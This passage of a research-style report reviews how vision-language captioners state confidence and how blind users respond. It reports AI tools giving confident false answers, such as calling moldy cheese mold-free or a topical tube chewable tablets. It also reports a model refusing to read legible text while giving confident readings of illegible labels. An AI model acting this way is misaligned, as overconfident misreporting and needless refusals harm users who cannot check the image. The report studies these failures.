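|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

VL-Calibration-8B had a low ECE of 0.081, yet its confidence was on average 1.8 points higher when its reasoning was hidden (95% interval 0.5 to 2.9). The interval for the 4B version includes zero.

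TGS-self has a serious flaw, however, because a model that uses its reasoning perfectly can score zero. Suppose a model is right on seven of ten problems. Its stated confidence is 70% for every answer when its reasoning is hidden, but 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones when the reasoning is visible. Average confidence is 70% in both conditions, so TGS-self is 0. The same happens whenever a model is well calibrated in both conditions, since both averages then equal its accuracy. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that confidence is independent of the reasoning. Comparing AUROC with and without the reasoning would be more informative.

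TGS-pair avoids this problem because the researchers know which version is flawed. Planted errors lowered VL-Calibration-8B's confidence by only 6.5 points on average. But the errors were subtle. They changed a median of 1.6% of the words in a description, and another VLM picked out the flawed version in only 72% to 76% of pairs (guessing would give 50%). When the error was in the description or reasoning, the final answer was still right, so a model that checked the answer against the image had good reason to stay confident.

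The most relevant result for captioners comes from a smaller test on GQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. VL-Calibration-8B was better calibrated on average there than the model it was trained from (an ECE of 0.246 against 0.338), but planted errors lowered its confidence by only 1 point, compared with 14 points before training.

### How far the results reach

Yang and colleagues show that a model's stated confidence can be nearly independent of its written account of an image, but they never changed the image itself, so their tests don't show whether confidence depends on it. VL-Calibration-4B became much less confident when Xiao and colleagues removed the images from mathematics problems, even though its confidence hardly changes when a description contains a false detail. A missing image is much easier to detect than a misread label, and visual hallucination was the most common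 cause of the relatively high-confidence wrong answers that Xiao and colleagues reviewed.

The models were also small, at 4 and 8 billion parameters. A third model, InternVL3.5-8B, had similar scores, but its language model comes from the same Qwen family. Most of the questions were mathematical or logical problems with a single answer. On A-OKVQA, which uses everyday photos, VL-Calibration's TGS-self was positive at both sizes (0.067 and 0.029). Larger commercial models may behave differently, and outsiders can't repeat the hiding test on them without access to their internal computation.

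No one appears to have published a reply to the paper or a replication of it. The nearest independent support is *ADVICE*, an earlier text-only study. According to Yang and colleagues, it found that stated confidence hardly changed when the answer was swapped.

### The same test on captions

Captions would suit this kind of experiment. "Describe this image" contains no clue to what the image shows, so a captioner can't justify high confidence from the wording of the request. A test could work like this:

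1. The captioner describes a photo and states a confidence for each claim, such as 95% for "it contains shampoo" and 90% for "the bottle is white".
2. Researchers find the part of the photo that one claim depends on, here the label.
3. They make altered copies. One has a blurred label and another has an equally large blur on the counter. A third has no bottle, with the background filled in, as *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does with objects in everyday photos. A fourth shows a different bottle.
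4. They give the captioner each copy with the original caption and ask for its confidence in every claim again. *VIGOR* (2026) makes a similar comparison for single words, by recomputing the probability of a chosen word without the image.
5. They compare the changes for each claim.

With the label blurred, confidence in "shampoo" should fall and confidence in "white" should not. Blurring the counter should affect neither. The test could use the difference as its score:

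dependence = drop when the label is blurred − drop when the counter is blurred

If confidence in "shampoo" falls by 55 points in the first case and 5 in the second, the score is the difference, 50 points. The captioner that states 60% for every label claim would score 0, even if its ECE is low.

Some confidence may be justified even when nobody can read the label, because a bottle on the edge of a bath is more likely to hold shampoo than one under a sink. The biggest drop in confidence is therefore not always the best. Researchers would need many photos to measure how often such claims are true once the label is blurred, and then compare that rate with the confidence. They should also plant false claims in captions of unaltered photos, for example by changing "shampoo" to "conditioner", and let the captioner write a new caption for each copy, because leaving out the claim or adding a hedge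 would also be a good response.

The most important test replaces the photo with one of a different bottle. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested models with the right image, a blank one and a wrong one of the same kind. Training stopped the models from inventing evidence for blank images, but they still invented it for some wrong images and declined to answer about some valid ones. A captioner could pass a test with blank photos and still state 95% confidence that a bottle contains shampoo when the photo shows bathroom cleaner.

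## Captioning products in use and what their users report

The captioning products that blind people use rarely state confidence, and researchers who study it usually have to prompt a model for it. Garg and colleagues note that most platforms do little to help users understand errors, which they could do by giving a confidence rate or several possible descriptions, for example. Users have to judge a caption by its wording, their own experience and whatever they can confirm by touch or smell.

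### What the products tell users

At least one early product stated its confidence as a number. MacLeod and colleagues, in their research with blind people, report that Microsoft's online captioner, CaptionBot, used wording such as "I'm 98% sure that's ...".

In 2016, Facebook launched automatic alt text, which generated written descriptions of images that a screen reader could read aloud. Facebook's engineers included a label only if the software was right at least 80% of the time when it applied that label, and each description began with "Image may contain". The 80% threshold kept out the least reliable labels, but users heard the same hedge before a label that was right 80% of the time and one that was right 99% of the time.

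Microsoft 365, which includes Word and PowerPoint, also generates alt text. According to Microsoft, every description carries a disclaimer that it may be inaccurate. The company warns that heavily blurred, abstract or low-contrast images may get worse descriptions, and that nobody should use the feature for medical, legal or financial decisions. Like a captioner that always states 65% confidence, a disclaimer on every description doesn't show users which ones are wrong. The disclaimer is more useful to a sighted author, who can compare the text with the picture before sharing the document.

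Garg and colleagues' respondents most often used Be My AI (77%) and Microsoft's Seeing AI (70%), which both give some feedback about the user's photo. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or barcode into view. Be My AI may suggest taking another picture or contacting a sighted volunteer. Of the 47 people who commented on Be My AI's feedback, 26 had good experiences with it, while others found it too vague to act on. One wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo was not good enough.

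Feedback about the photo is a rough guide to reliability, since captioners make more mistakes on bad photos. But it applies to the whole image, not to each detail in the caption. A captioner may correctly report that a bottle is white from a blurred photo, or misread the label in a sharp one.

One new product, Guided Vision in Gemini Live, describes what an Android phone's camera sees for blind and low-vision users, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026). *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) reports that a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found two gaps in major commercial systems of this kind: they do not indicate how reliable each output is, and they cannot interrupt other output with urgent hazard warnings.

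### Wrong captions on record

There are few published cases of a product misidentifying an object while giving a high confidence percentage. The closest examples come from research. For instance, an experimental captioner identified pills as seasoning with 62% confidence, and GPT-4V counted five octopuses as one with 100% confidence.

Wrong answers with no stated doubt are much easier to find. Three recent studies of users contain examples:

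- Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report on a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind.
- Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Say It My Way*, a study led from the University of Maryland, followed 11 blind people who used Be My AI.
- Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app called VisionPal, which they had modeled on Seeing AI.

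The table sets some of these answers, and two captions from Garg and colleagues' test of VLMs, beside what was really there.

| System | What it told the user | What was there | Who noticed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed AI tool | "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day" | A tube of topical medication | The user | Hanuschock and Silverman |
| Be My AI | A bag of salad expired in "February 2024" | A newer bag | The user | Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues |
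| Be My AI | A dog bed cost $699.90 | A price of $69.99 | The user | Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues |
| VisionPal | "there is no visible blue mold on the cheese" | Moldy cheese | A friend nearby | Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | A 12-pack of Pepsi Zero Sugar | A 12-pack of Sprite Zero | The researchers | Garg and colleagues |
| Molmo 72B | A box of Land O'Lakes butter | A pod of Bigelow lemon tea | The researchers | Garg and colleagues |

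The first four are answers to questions, and the last two are captions.

### What users report

The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults in 2025, including 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images or read text aloud. Of these, 61 (21%) said that a mistake by the AI had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One person used an AI tool to read tax forms that did not work with a screen reader, and found serious errors only by checking with a human. Another person, who had used AI for a question about a topical medication, called the answer an "obvious error" and stopped using AI for such tasks.

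Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users suffer more harm because they can't check descriptions visually and may use them for more important tasks, such as reading medical and financial documents. Frequency of use probably matters too. About half of the blind and low-vision users relied on AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of the sighted users, so they had many more chances to encounter a harmful mistake.

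Despite this, users with disabilities were slightly more likely than others to rate the descriptions as mostly accurate (59% against 52%). They were less likely than others to give that rating to subtitles that software generates from speech (50% against 59%). *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), the main report on the survey, concludes that disabled people are better at detecting errors in subtitles than in image descriptions. That is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Only 54 of the 527 disabled people who used subtitles were deaf or hard of hearing, so most could compare the text with the sound.

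Respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey described how they had discovered mistakes. One became suspicious when a prescription was taking too long to finish and called the pharmacy. Another used the wrong lotion and didn't know it had left a white film on her skin until someone told her. Others reported that a tool had identified green beans as spark plugs and a pregnancy test as a pen. On average, though, respondents said that captions left out critical information more often than they contained false information.

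In the Maryland study, participants first tried Be My AI on five tasks in a laboratory and then used it at home for ten days. The researchers collected 418 interactions, 363 of them from the home period. Participants considered most of the home interactions successful, meaning that they had reached their goal as far as they could tell. In the laboratory, one woman gave the feedback "helpful" although the app's responses alone had not been enough for her to find the door. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that some participants may have wanted to be positive about the technology.

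Participants usually recognized an error when it contradicted something they already knew or when acting on it failed. The woman with the salad knew it couldn't be that old. But a few accepted wrong answers, typically about text in complicated layouts such as microwave control panels. Because the researchers had the photos, they could find mistakes participants had missed.

Some participants challenged answers they doubted. The man who heard that the dog bed cost $699.90 asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" Be My AI then gave the right price, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had examined the image again or simply agreed with him. Asking "What is the price?" again would have been a better test because it doesn't suggest an answer, although a model can also repeat the same mistake.

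Another participant broke her questions into smaller ones, which she called "the only way" to be sure an answer was completely correct. This can reveal contradictions between answers, but not a misreading they all share.

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about how they verify and contest AI errors. Their strategies included using other senses and asking sighted people. Touch can distinguish a tube from a box of tablets, but not a 100 mg tablet from a 200 mg one. Hallucinations came up in interviews with 14 users of Be My AI in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), as did mistakes about social situations and people's identities.

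Nearly half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said it usually took them two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product, and most needed two or three photos. Checking with a sighted person takes more time, which may help explain why more than half rarely or never did so.

### Why these reports can't give an error rate

A single credible account can establish that a certain kind of mistake happens, what it led to and how the user found out. Many accounts together can show which tasks cause trouble and how people protect themselves. They can't show how often captions are wrong, because users who never discover an error do not report it. The number of reports depends on several things:

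reported errors = captions heard × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose two apps each produce 1,000 captions (invented figures). The first makes 50 mistakes, and its users notice all of them. The second makes 200, and its users notice a quarter of them. If users report every mistake they notice, both apps get 50 reports, although the second is wrong four times as often.

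The share of errors that users notice is hard to estimate and probably varies widely. In an experiment with common foods that Garg and colleagues cite, users noticed half. Absurd mistakes are easier to catch than plausible ones, so surveys are likely to overrepresent them. A person holding a tube will question an instruction to chew tablets, but might follow an instruction with the wrong number of daily applications and report nothing.

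The 21% in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey is also a share of people, not of captions. If each person had heard 1,000 captions and harmful mistakes occurred at random, a rate of about one in 4,200 captions would have been enough to affect 21% of them. If each had heard only 100, the rate would have to be about one in 420. Both rates include only mistakes that the user noticed and considered harmful.

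### Error rates when researchers check the answers

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing VisionPal's output with the users' photos. Participants used the app, which ran on GPT-4o, for two weeks in late 2024. It captioned each photo in one sentence, and users could then ask questions.

The captions were mostly right, and 92% contained no false detail. The answers to questions were much less reliable. Participants asked 549 questions that the photos contained enough information to answer:

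| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partly correct, nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Refused to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 | 4.0% |

In total, 22% of the responses contained something false, rising to 26% for the 468 questions that the app tried to answer. Text and graphics were the most difficult, with errors in 46% of the answers to the 118 such questions it tried to answer. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as giving wrong cooking times or confusing 100 mg of a medicine with 200 mg.

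The captions probably did better because the model could choose what to mention. A model asked to describe a package in one sentence can skip the small print, but a model asked for the cooking time cannot. A single confidence figure for the whole app would therefore understate the reliability of its captions and overstate the reliability of its answers about text.

The model's refusals did not reliably show which text it could read. When it refused to read text, it was usually because it treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it still tried to give what the researchers describe as "confident-sounding answers". It could therefore refuse to read a legible letter to a blind user and then give a fluent reading of an illegible label. In the Maryland study, Be My AI's refusals also depended on the topic. It tended to avoid estimating distances, even when a participant asked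 it to guess how deep some snow was, and it referred people who wanted medication advice to professionals.

Participants' trust was high compared with the app's accuracy. They rated the information as trustworthy or extremely trustworthy in 61% of the 446 completed diary entries and chose one of the two lowest ratings in only 6%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the error rate, because an entry could contain several questions or none. Low ratings typically came after someone had checked an answer immediately, by acting on it or asking a sighted person, and found it wrong.

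The study is a limited guide to products in late 2026. GPT-4o is an old model, and VisionPal was a research app. The participants were experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the AI alone. The error rate also excludes 77 questions that could not be answered from the photos, where the best response would have been to say so.

Garg and colleagues offer a closer look at how photo quality affects captions. They selected 1,859 product photos taken by blind people, 729 without faults and 1,130 with at least one. Four researchers then checked all 7,436 captions from four VLMs by hand. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety. The share of correct captions was:

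| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Bad framing | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

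Nearly 60% of the flawed photos had more than one fault, so the lower rows are not rare cases. Small differences between photos could also change the result. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when the label was blurred and sideways and half of the letter M was outside the frame. Three of the four succeeded with a second photo that had the same blur and rotation but showed the whole M.

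These figures count omissions as errors, along with false statements. A caption that correctly identified a box of candy but left out "chewy" was marked incorrect, even though everything in it might be true. Such a caption fails a user who needs to know the variety, but it would not make a captioner overconfident under scoring rules that check only the claims it makes. The test also excluded photos that most human annotators could not recognize and photos with several products, so accuracy on everything that blind people photograph could be lower. Newer models might do better on the same photos.

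The table also shows why a confidence figure would have to vary with the photo. GPT-4.1 got 84% of the full set right. If a captioning product based on it stated 84% confidence in every identification, the figure would match its average accuracy on these photos, but it would be 14 points too low for photos without faults and 20 points too high for those with blur, bad framing and rotation.

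## Experiments with people who cannot see the image

Few products state a confidence figure, so evidence of how one affects people's decisions has to come from experiments rather than user reports. In these experiments, researchers control the wording and know what each picture shows. The participants are either blind and low-vision (BLV) people or people recruited online who aren't shown the picture.

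### A skateboarder who was Hillary Clinton

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, ran a set of interviews and an online experiment. In the interviews, six people who were blind or had only minimal light perception used a screen reader to read 14 tweets, each with an image and a caption from Microsoft's captioning software. Six of the captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that software had written the captions, explained the phrases that signalled its confidence, and warned that some captions would be wrong.

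One tweet from Hillary Clinton said that some people might think "our best days are behind us" and urged readers to prove them wrong. The photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage in front of a crowd. The caption began "I am not really confident, but" and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night.

One participant, a 56-year-old woman who had been blind since birth, said that she only half trusted the captions and normally asked her daughter about a picture before sharing it. But she said of this tweet, "I probably would have just retweeted it." She had made the caption fit the text by imagining an older man on the skateboard, so that the line about best days made sense. When she learned what the photo showed, she imagined her friends asking whether she supported Clinton.

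Others did the same with a New York Times tweet that asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption, again with a hedge, described a person holding a tennis racquet. One man suggested that the person might be a gay tennis player. Another expected the linked article to explain the racquet. He said he would understand if it was really a beach ball or a badminton racquet, so he had allowed for a small error but not for an entirely wrong caption. He also considered the confidence statements the least useful information in the captions.

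Six people's accounts of what they would do are too few to estimate how often hedges fail. But the skateboard caption is a clear example of an appropriate hedge failing. The caption was wrong, and the software had signalled low confidence in it. The participant believed it anyway, although she had heard an explanation of such hedges at most an hour earlier.

### Four ways to word the same confidence

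In the online experiment, MacLeod and colleagues tested whether other wordings would make people more skeptical. They drew on research into framing effects, in which the wording of a fact changes how people respond to it. In one study they cite, people were more cautious about surgery when they read the chance of dying than when they read the chance of surviving.

The participants were 100 Twitter users with visual impairments, who each judged ten captioned tweets. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four wordings. A positive wording gave the chance that the caption was right, and a negative one gave the chance that it was wrong. Each came either as a number or in words. For a caption with 80% confidence, the versions with numbers were "There's an 80% chance that's" and "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's". The versions in words depended on the range:

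| Wording | Over 85% | 61–85% | 26–60% | 25% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | "I'm absolutely sure" | "I'm really confident" | "I'm pretty sure" | "I'm only sort of confident" |
| Negative | "There's no way I'm wrong" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong" | "I'm not completely sure" | "I have absolutely no idea", followed by a best guess |

Four of the captions fitted their tweets well, four fitted badly, and two were in between. Participants rated how much each caption improved their understanding of the image on a scale from 1 to 5. They also used three-point scales to rate whether they trusted the caption and whether they found it detailed enough.

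The wording made no significant difference to people's trust in the captions overall, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. It did make a difference for some groups of captions:

| Rating | Captions | Positive wording | Negative wording | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (3-point scale) | Bad fit | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| Understanding of image (5-point scale) | Bad fit | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| Understanding of image (5-point scale) | Good fit | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
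| Enough detail (3-point scale) | Low confidence | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.14 |

All of these effects are small by the usual convention, in which an r of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Numerical and verbal wording did not differ significantly. MacLeod and colleagues recommend negative wording because it made people more skeptical of the poorly fitting captions, all of which were at least partly wrong.

The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than it looks. The trust result has a test statistic of 3.37, based on about 400 ratings from 100 people, who each rated four captions. If each person's four ratings were perfectly correlated, the statistic would be about 1.7, which is not significant. The researchers also made dozens of comparisons, some of which could look significant by chance.

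The positive and negative phrases also differ in strength. "I have absolutely no idea" expresses much more doubt than "I'm only sort of confident", so the negative wording may have worked because it was blunter rather than because it was negative. The percentages don't always match either. For the skateboard caption, the paper lists a 23% chance of being right and a 67% chance of being wrong, which add up to 90% rather than 100%.

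A caption can also fit a tweet and still be wrong, which is a bigger problem. Two of the four captions that fitted well named things that weren't there. One described a bear in a wildlife photo of two otters, and the other described broccoli on a plate of pasta with pesto. Negative wording did not reduce trust in the captions that fitted well, and people found those captions slightly more helpful when they were worded negatively. The man with the bathroom cleaner has the same problem, because "shampoo" is a plausible description of a plastic bottle.

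The size of the stated confidence hardly affected trust. Average trust was 2.0 for the four captions with the highest confidence (about 98% on average) and 1.96 for the four with the lowest (about 16%). Paying more attention to the stated confidence would not always have helped, because the software gave 98% to "a horse standing on top of a lush green field" when the photo showed an alligator on a golf course.

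### Nine descriptions instead of one

Another way to signal doubt is to let people hear where descriptions disagree. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested this in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* with 15 blind and low-vision (BLV) people who already used AI descriptions. The researchers chose nine difficult images, including a blurred medicine bottle, a map full of numbers and an outfit that might or might not match. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times.

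For each image, a participant got one of three versions:

- a single description;
- a list of all nine descriptions;
- a combined view, which merged the nine into one text with the alternatives side by side and added a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

In the merged text, a coffee table might have a top of "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)", where the percentages are shares of the nine descriptions. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims, meaning claims that were incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. They then rated how reliable the description seemed. Each version was used 45 times in all:

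| | One description | List of nine | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| All flags, including opinions and irrelevant remarks | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average reliability rating (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined view as with a single description. This count includes mistaken flags, but the increase does not seem to come simply from people becoming more suspicious of everything, which should have lowered the share of flags that were right. Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, that share rose from 78% with one description to 80% with the list and 88% with the combined view.

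But this doesn't show that participants caught a larger share of the errors. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and therefore more errors. Participants correctly flagged an average of 0.4 claims per image with one description and 2.0 with the combined view. Suppose, for illustration, that the single description had two unreliable claims and the combined view had ten. Participants would then have caught a fifth in both cases. A full test would also need the number of errors they missed and the number of reliable claims they correctly left unflagged.

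The lower reliability ratings are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues picked images likely to make the models disagree, so lower ratings were probably deserved. They did not test easy images, where a similar drop would mean people had started to doubt good descriptions.

Participants also listened for different things when they had several descriptions instead of one. With one description, the most common reason for a flag was missing detail (13 of 24), which is a poor sign of error because a short description has less to get wrong. Five flags came from hedges such as "appears to be". One woman judged a description of a chart very reliable partly because it contained no words like "perhaps", although the description had some of the most factual errors in the study. With several descriptions, 95% of flags came from differences between them. These differences also caused some false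 alarms. For example, one participant doubted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned the country.

A larger study of text answers suggests something similar. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. When the passages conflicted, readers rated the AI as less capable but did better on questions about what they had read, though understanding a passage does not mean knowing whether it is true. The improvement in comprehension was greater with two passages than with three.

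*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes ImageExplorer, a system that lets blind users explore an image by touch in several layers of detail. Participants were more skeptical of AI errors when they used it than when they read captions.

### When the models make the same mistake

Hearing several descriptions helps only if they differ where they are wrong. If all nine descriptions call the bathroom cleaner shampoo, the combined view lists "shampoo" under agreements. The man with the bottle would then have more reason to believe the error than if he had heard it only once. A participant in Chen and colleagues' study said she felt "pretty secure" about whatever the models agreed on.

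Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they fail on different images. Suppose three models each misread 20% of labels (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. Even if they give the same wrong answer whenever all three fail, a unanimous answer is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. If instead the same blurred labels mislead all three in the same way, they always agree, and a unanimous answer is wrong 20% of the time, though the user hears "3 of 3" in both cases.

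Real models probably fall in between. In Garg and colleagues' test, for example, all four models failed on the same photo of a Mucinex box, although they may not have given the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues did not report how often participants accepted an error that all the models shared.

Blind users already rely on agreement between answers in daily life. One person whom Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues followed said she would ask about a color "a couple of times to make sure". For medication labels and medical reports, participants wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm the answer. A sighted person is unlikely to share a model's language prior, but other AI tools may share it.

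### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

A model can also explain its answer. The explanation might help a user notice a mistake, but a fluent one can make a wrong answer more believable. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photo of a building with a clock. Asked what time of day the photo showed, a VLM answered noon and explained that the sun was at its highest, that there was a clock on the building and that the shadows confirmed it. The correct answer was afternoon, and the explanation never gave the time on the clock.

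He and colleagues compute two scores to warn users about such explanations. The first, visual fidelity, measures how much of the explanation matches the picture. A language model turns the visual details into yes/no questions, and a VLM answers them while looking at the image:

visual fidelity = questions answered yes ÷ all questions

The other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. The software hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation. Another model then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one:

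contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer ÷ total support for all answers

For the clock photo, half of the details matched the image, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation's support was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and close to 0 for the other answers. Contrastiveness was 0.98 divided by the total of 1.71, or 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, which is low enough to be a clear warning about the explanation.

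To test the scores, He and colleagues recruited people online and had them judge answers from LLaVA-1.5 without seeing the images. Participants marked each answer correct, incorrect or unsure, earning ten cents for a right judgment and losing ten cents for a wrong one. Half of the answers were correct. Each version of the test had 30 participants and 300 judgments.

In one version, people saw the answer first, then the explanation, then the scores. Averaged over the seven groups that judged questions about everyday photos, the share of "unsure" responses fell from 71% to 24% once the explanation appeared. The explanations persuaded more people to decide, but accuracy among those who decided barely changed, from 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. As a result, the number of wrong decisions rose.

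In the main experiment, different groups saw the explanation alone, with a score, or with a random number labeled as the AI's confidence. He and colleagues report the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and their other figures also give the share of right answers accepted:

| Shown with the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy when not unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
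| Nothing | 79% | 61% | 59% |
| Random number | 69% | 51% | 60% |
| Product of the two scores | 81% | 45% | 70% |

The random number reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and the acceptance of right ones by almost as much. People became more doubtful but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The product of the two scores reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points without reducing the acceptance of right ones. A fall in misplaced trust is therefore not enough evidence that a confidence figure works, because the random number produced two-thirds of the same fall.

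Even with the best score, people accepted 45% of the wrong answers. The scores may also be less useful with better models. GPT-4o checked the answers here and is much stronger than LLaVA-1.5, which may explain much of the benefit. When GPT-4o itself answered questions that blind people had asked about their own photos, the product was slightly higher for answers marked wrong than for those marked right. Some of this came from incorrect labels. An expert checked 20 high-scoring GPT-4o answers that the benchmark counted as wrong and considered 12 of them valid.

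He and colleagues also report that better-calibrated scores led to better decisions, with ECE explaining about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy. But the comparison included only four kinds of score, so a relationship this strong could easily arise by chance.

### Numbers, words and evidence

It is still unclear whether captions should express doubt in numbers or in words. MacLeod and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but their experiment could have missed a small one. Their phrases were also less precise than numbers, since captions with 5% and 25% confidence both got "I'm only sort of confident". They cite earlier research in which people overestimated the likelihood of rare events when they read a description in words instead of a number.

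Chen and colleagues asked participants how they wanted to hear the level of support for each claim. On average, they ranked a count by model first (such as "3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini") and a percentage second. Having no indicator came third, and phrases such as "moderately supported" came last. Four participants called the phrases ambiguous, though two people liked them best because they sounded more natural. The study did not test which format led to the best judgments.

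Words can tell users more than a number can, because they can specify what is in doubt. In one version of their experiment, He and colleagues replaced the visual fidelity score with short statements listing which details the checking model had and had not confirmed. Participants accepted 59% of wrong answers about everyday photos with the score and 45% with the statements, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. On blind people's own questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 69%.

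Participants were less accurate when they saw which other answers the explanation also supported than when they saw a contrastiveness score (61% versus 64%), and they rejected almost twice as many right answers. So "the brand name could not be confirmed" might work better in a caption than "this could also be conditioner", although nobody tested those sentences.

The label on a number made little difference. He and colleagues showed the same product score as general confidence, as confidence that the explanation described the image accurately, and as confidence that it ruled out the other choices. Accuracy was 70%, 68% and 69%, respectively. They conclude that people respond to the number and not to its label.

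### Doubt in a speeded-up voice

Blind users usually hear captions instead of reading them, and many speed up the speech. Spoken captions could convey doubt through tone of voice as well as words, but only if listeners can still hear the doubt in faster speech. Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia (2024) tested this with 151 visually impaired and 170 sighted listeners in *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools*.

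Six actors had recorded three short sentences, such as "He is on a new medication", once in a confident tone and once in a doubtful one. The words were the same in both versions. Each listener heard all 36 recordings at one speed and rated how confident the speaker sounded, from 1 to 5. The gap between the two tones measures how well people could hear the difference:

| Speed | Visually impaired: confident | Visually impaired: doubtful | Gap | Sighted: gap |
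|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.46 | 1.97 | 1.49 | 1.72 |
| 1.5 times | 3.68 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| 2 times | 3.47 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| 2.5 times | 3.38 | 2.23 | 1.16 | 1.14 |

Visually impaired listeners were best at telling confident speakers from doubtful ones at 1.5 times normal speed. At double speed, the gap in perceived confidence was about a third smaller, mainly because doubtful speakers sounded more confident. In image captioning, this is more dangerous than confident speakers sounding doubtful. People who usually listened to sped-up media were better at hearing doubt than those who preferred normal speed.

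The sighted listeners' apparent advantage at double speed may not come from sight. Akter and colleagues recruited the two groups in different ways, and the visually impaired group was considerably older. The voices were also human, whereas screen readers use synthetic speech, which experienced users may follow better at high speed. At double speed, fewer than half of each group could write down a sentence perfectly, so some listeners had trouble with the words as well as the tone.

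The recordings contained no hedges, so the study doesn't show whether "I think" in a doubtful voice works better than either alone. Listeners were also asked how the speaker sounded, not whether they would act on the sentence. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) reports that listeners caught more mistakes in dictated text when the playback slowed down at words with low confidence scores. A screen reader could do the same for captions.

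### Three ways a number misleads

**The stated confidence is too high.** For example, one caption identified an alligator as a horse with 98% confidence. A user who takes that figure at face value will act on the caption when they should check it. Developers can measure this error without involving users, and can reduce it with post-hoc calibration and training.

**Listeners can apply the number to the wrong part of the caption.** The software gave a 94% chance to "a plate of food with broccoli", but the plate of food had no broccoli. A high figure might be justified for the plate, but a listener allergic to broccoli will apply it to the vegetable. Separate figures for each claim would help, but He and colleagues' result with the labels gives reason for doubt. If people respond to a number regardless of what it measures, they may also apply the figure for one claim to the rest of the caption.

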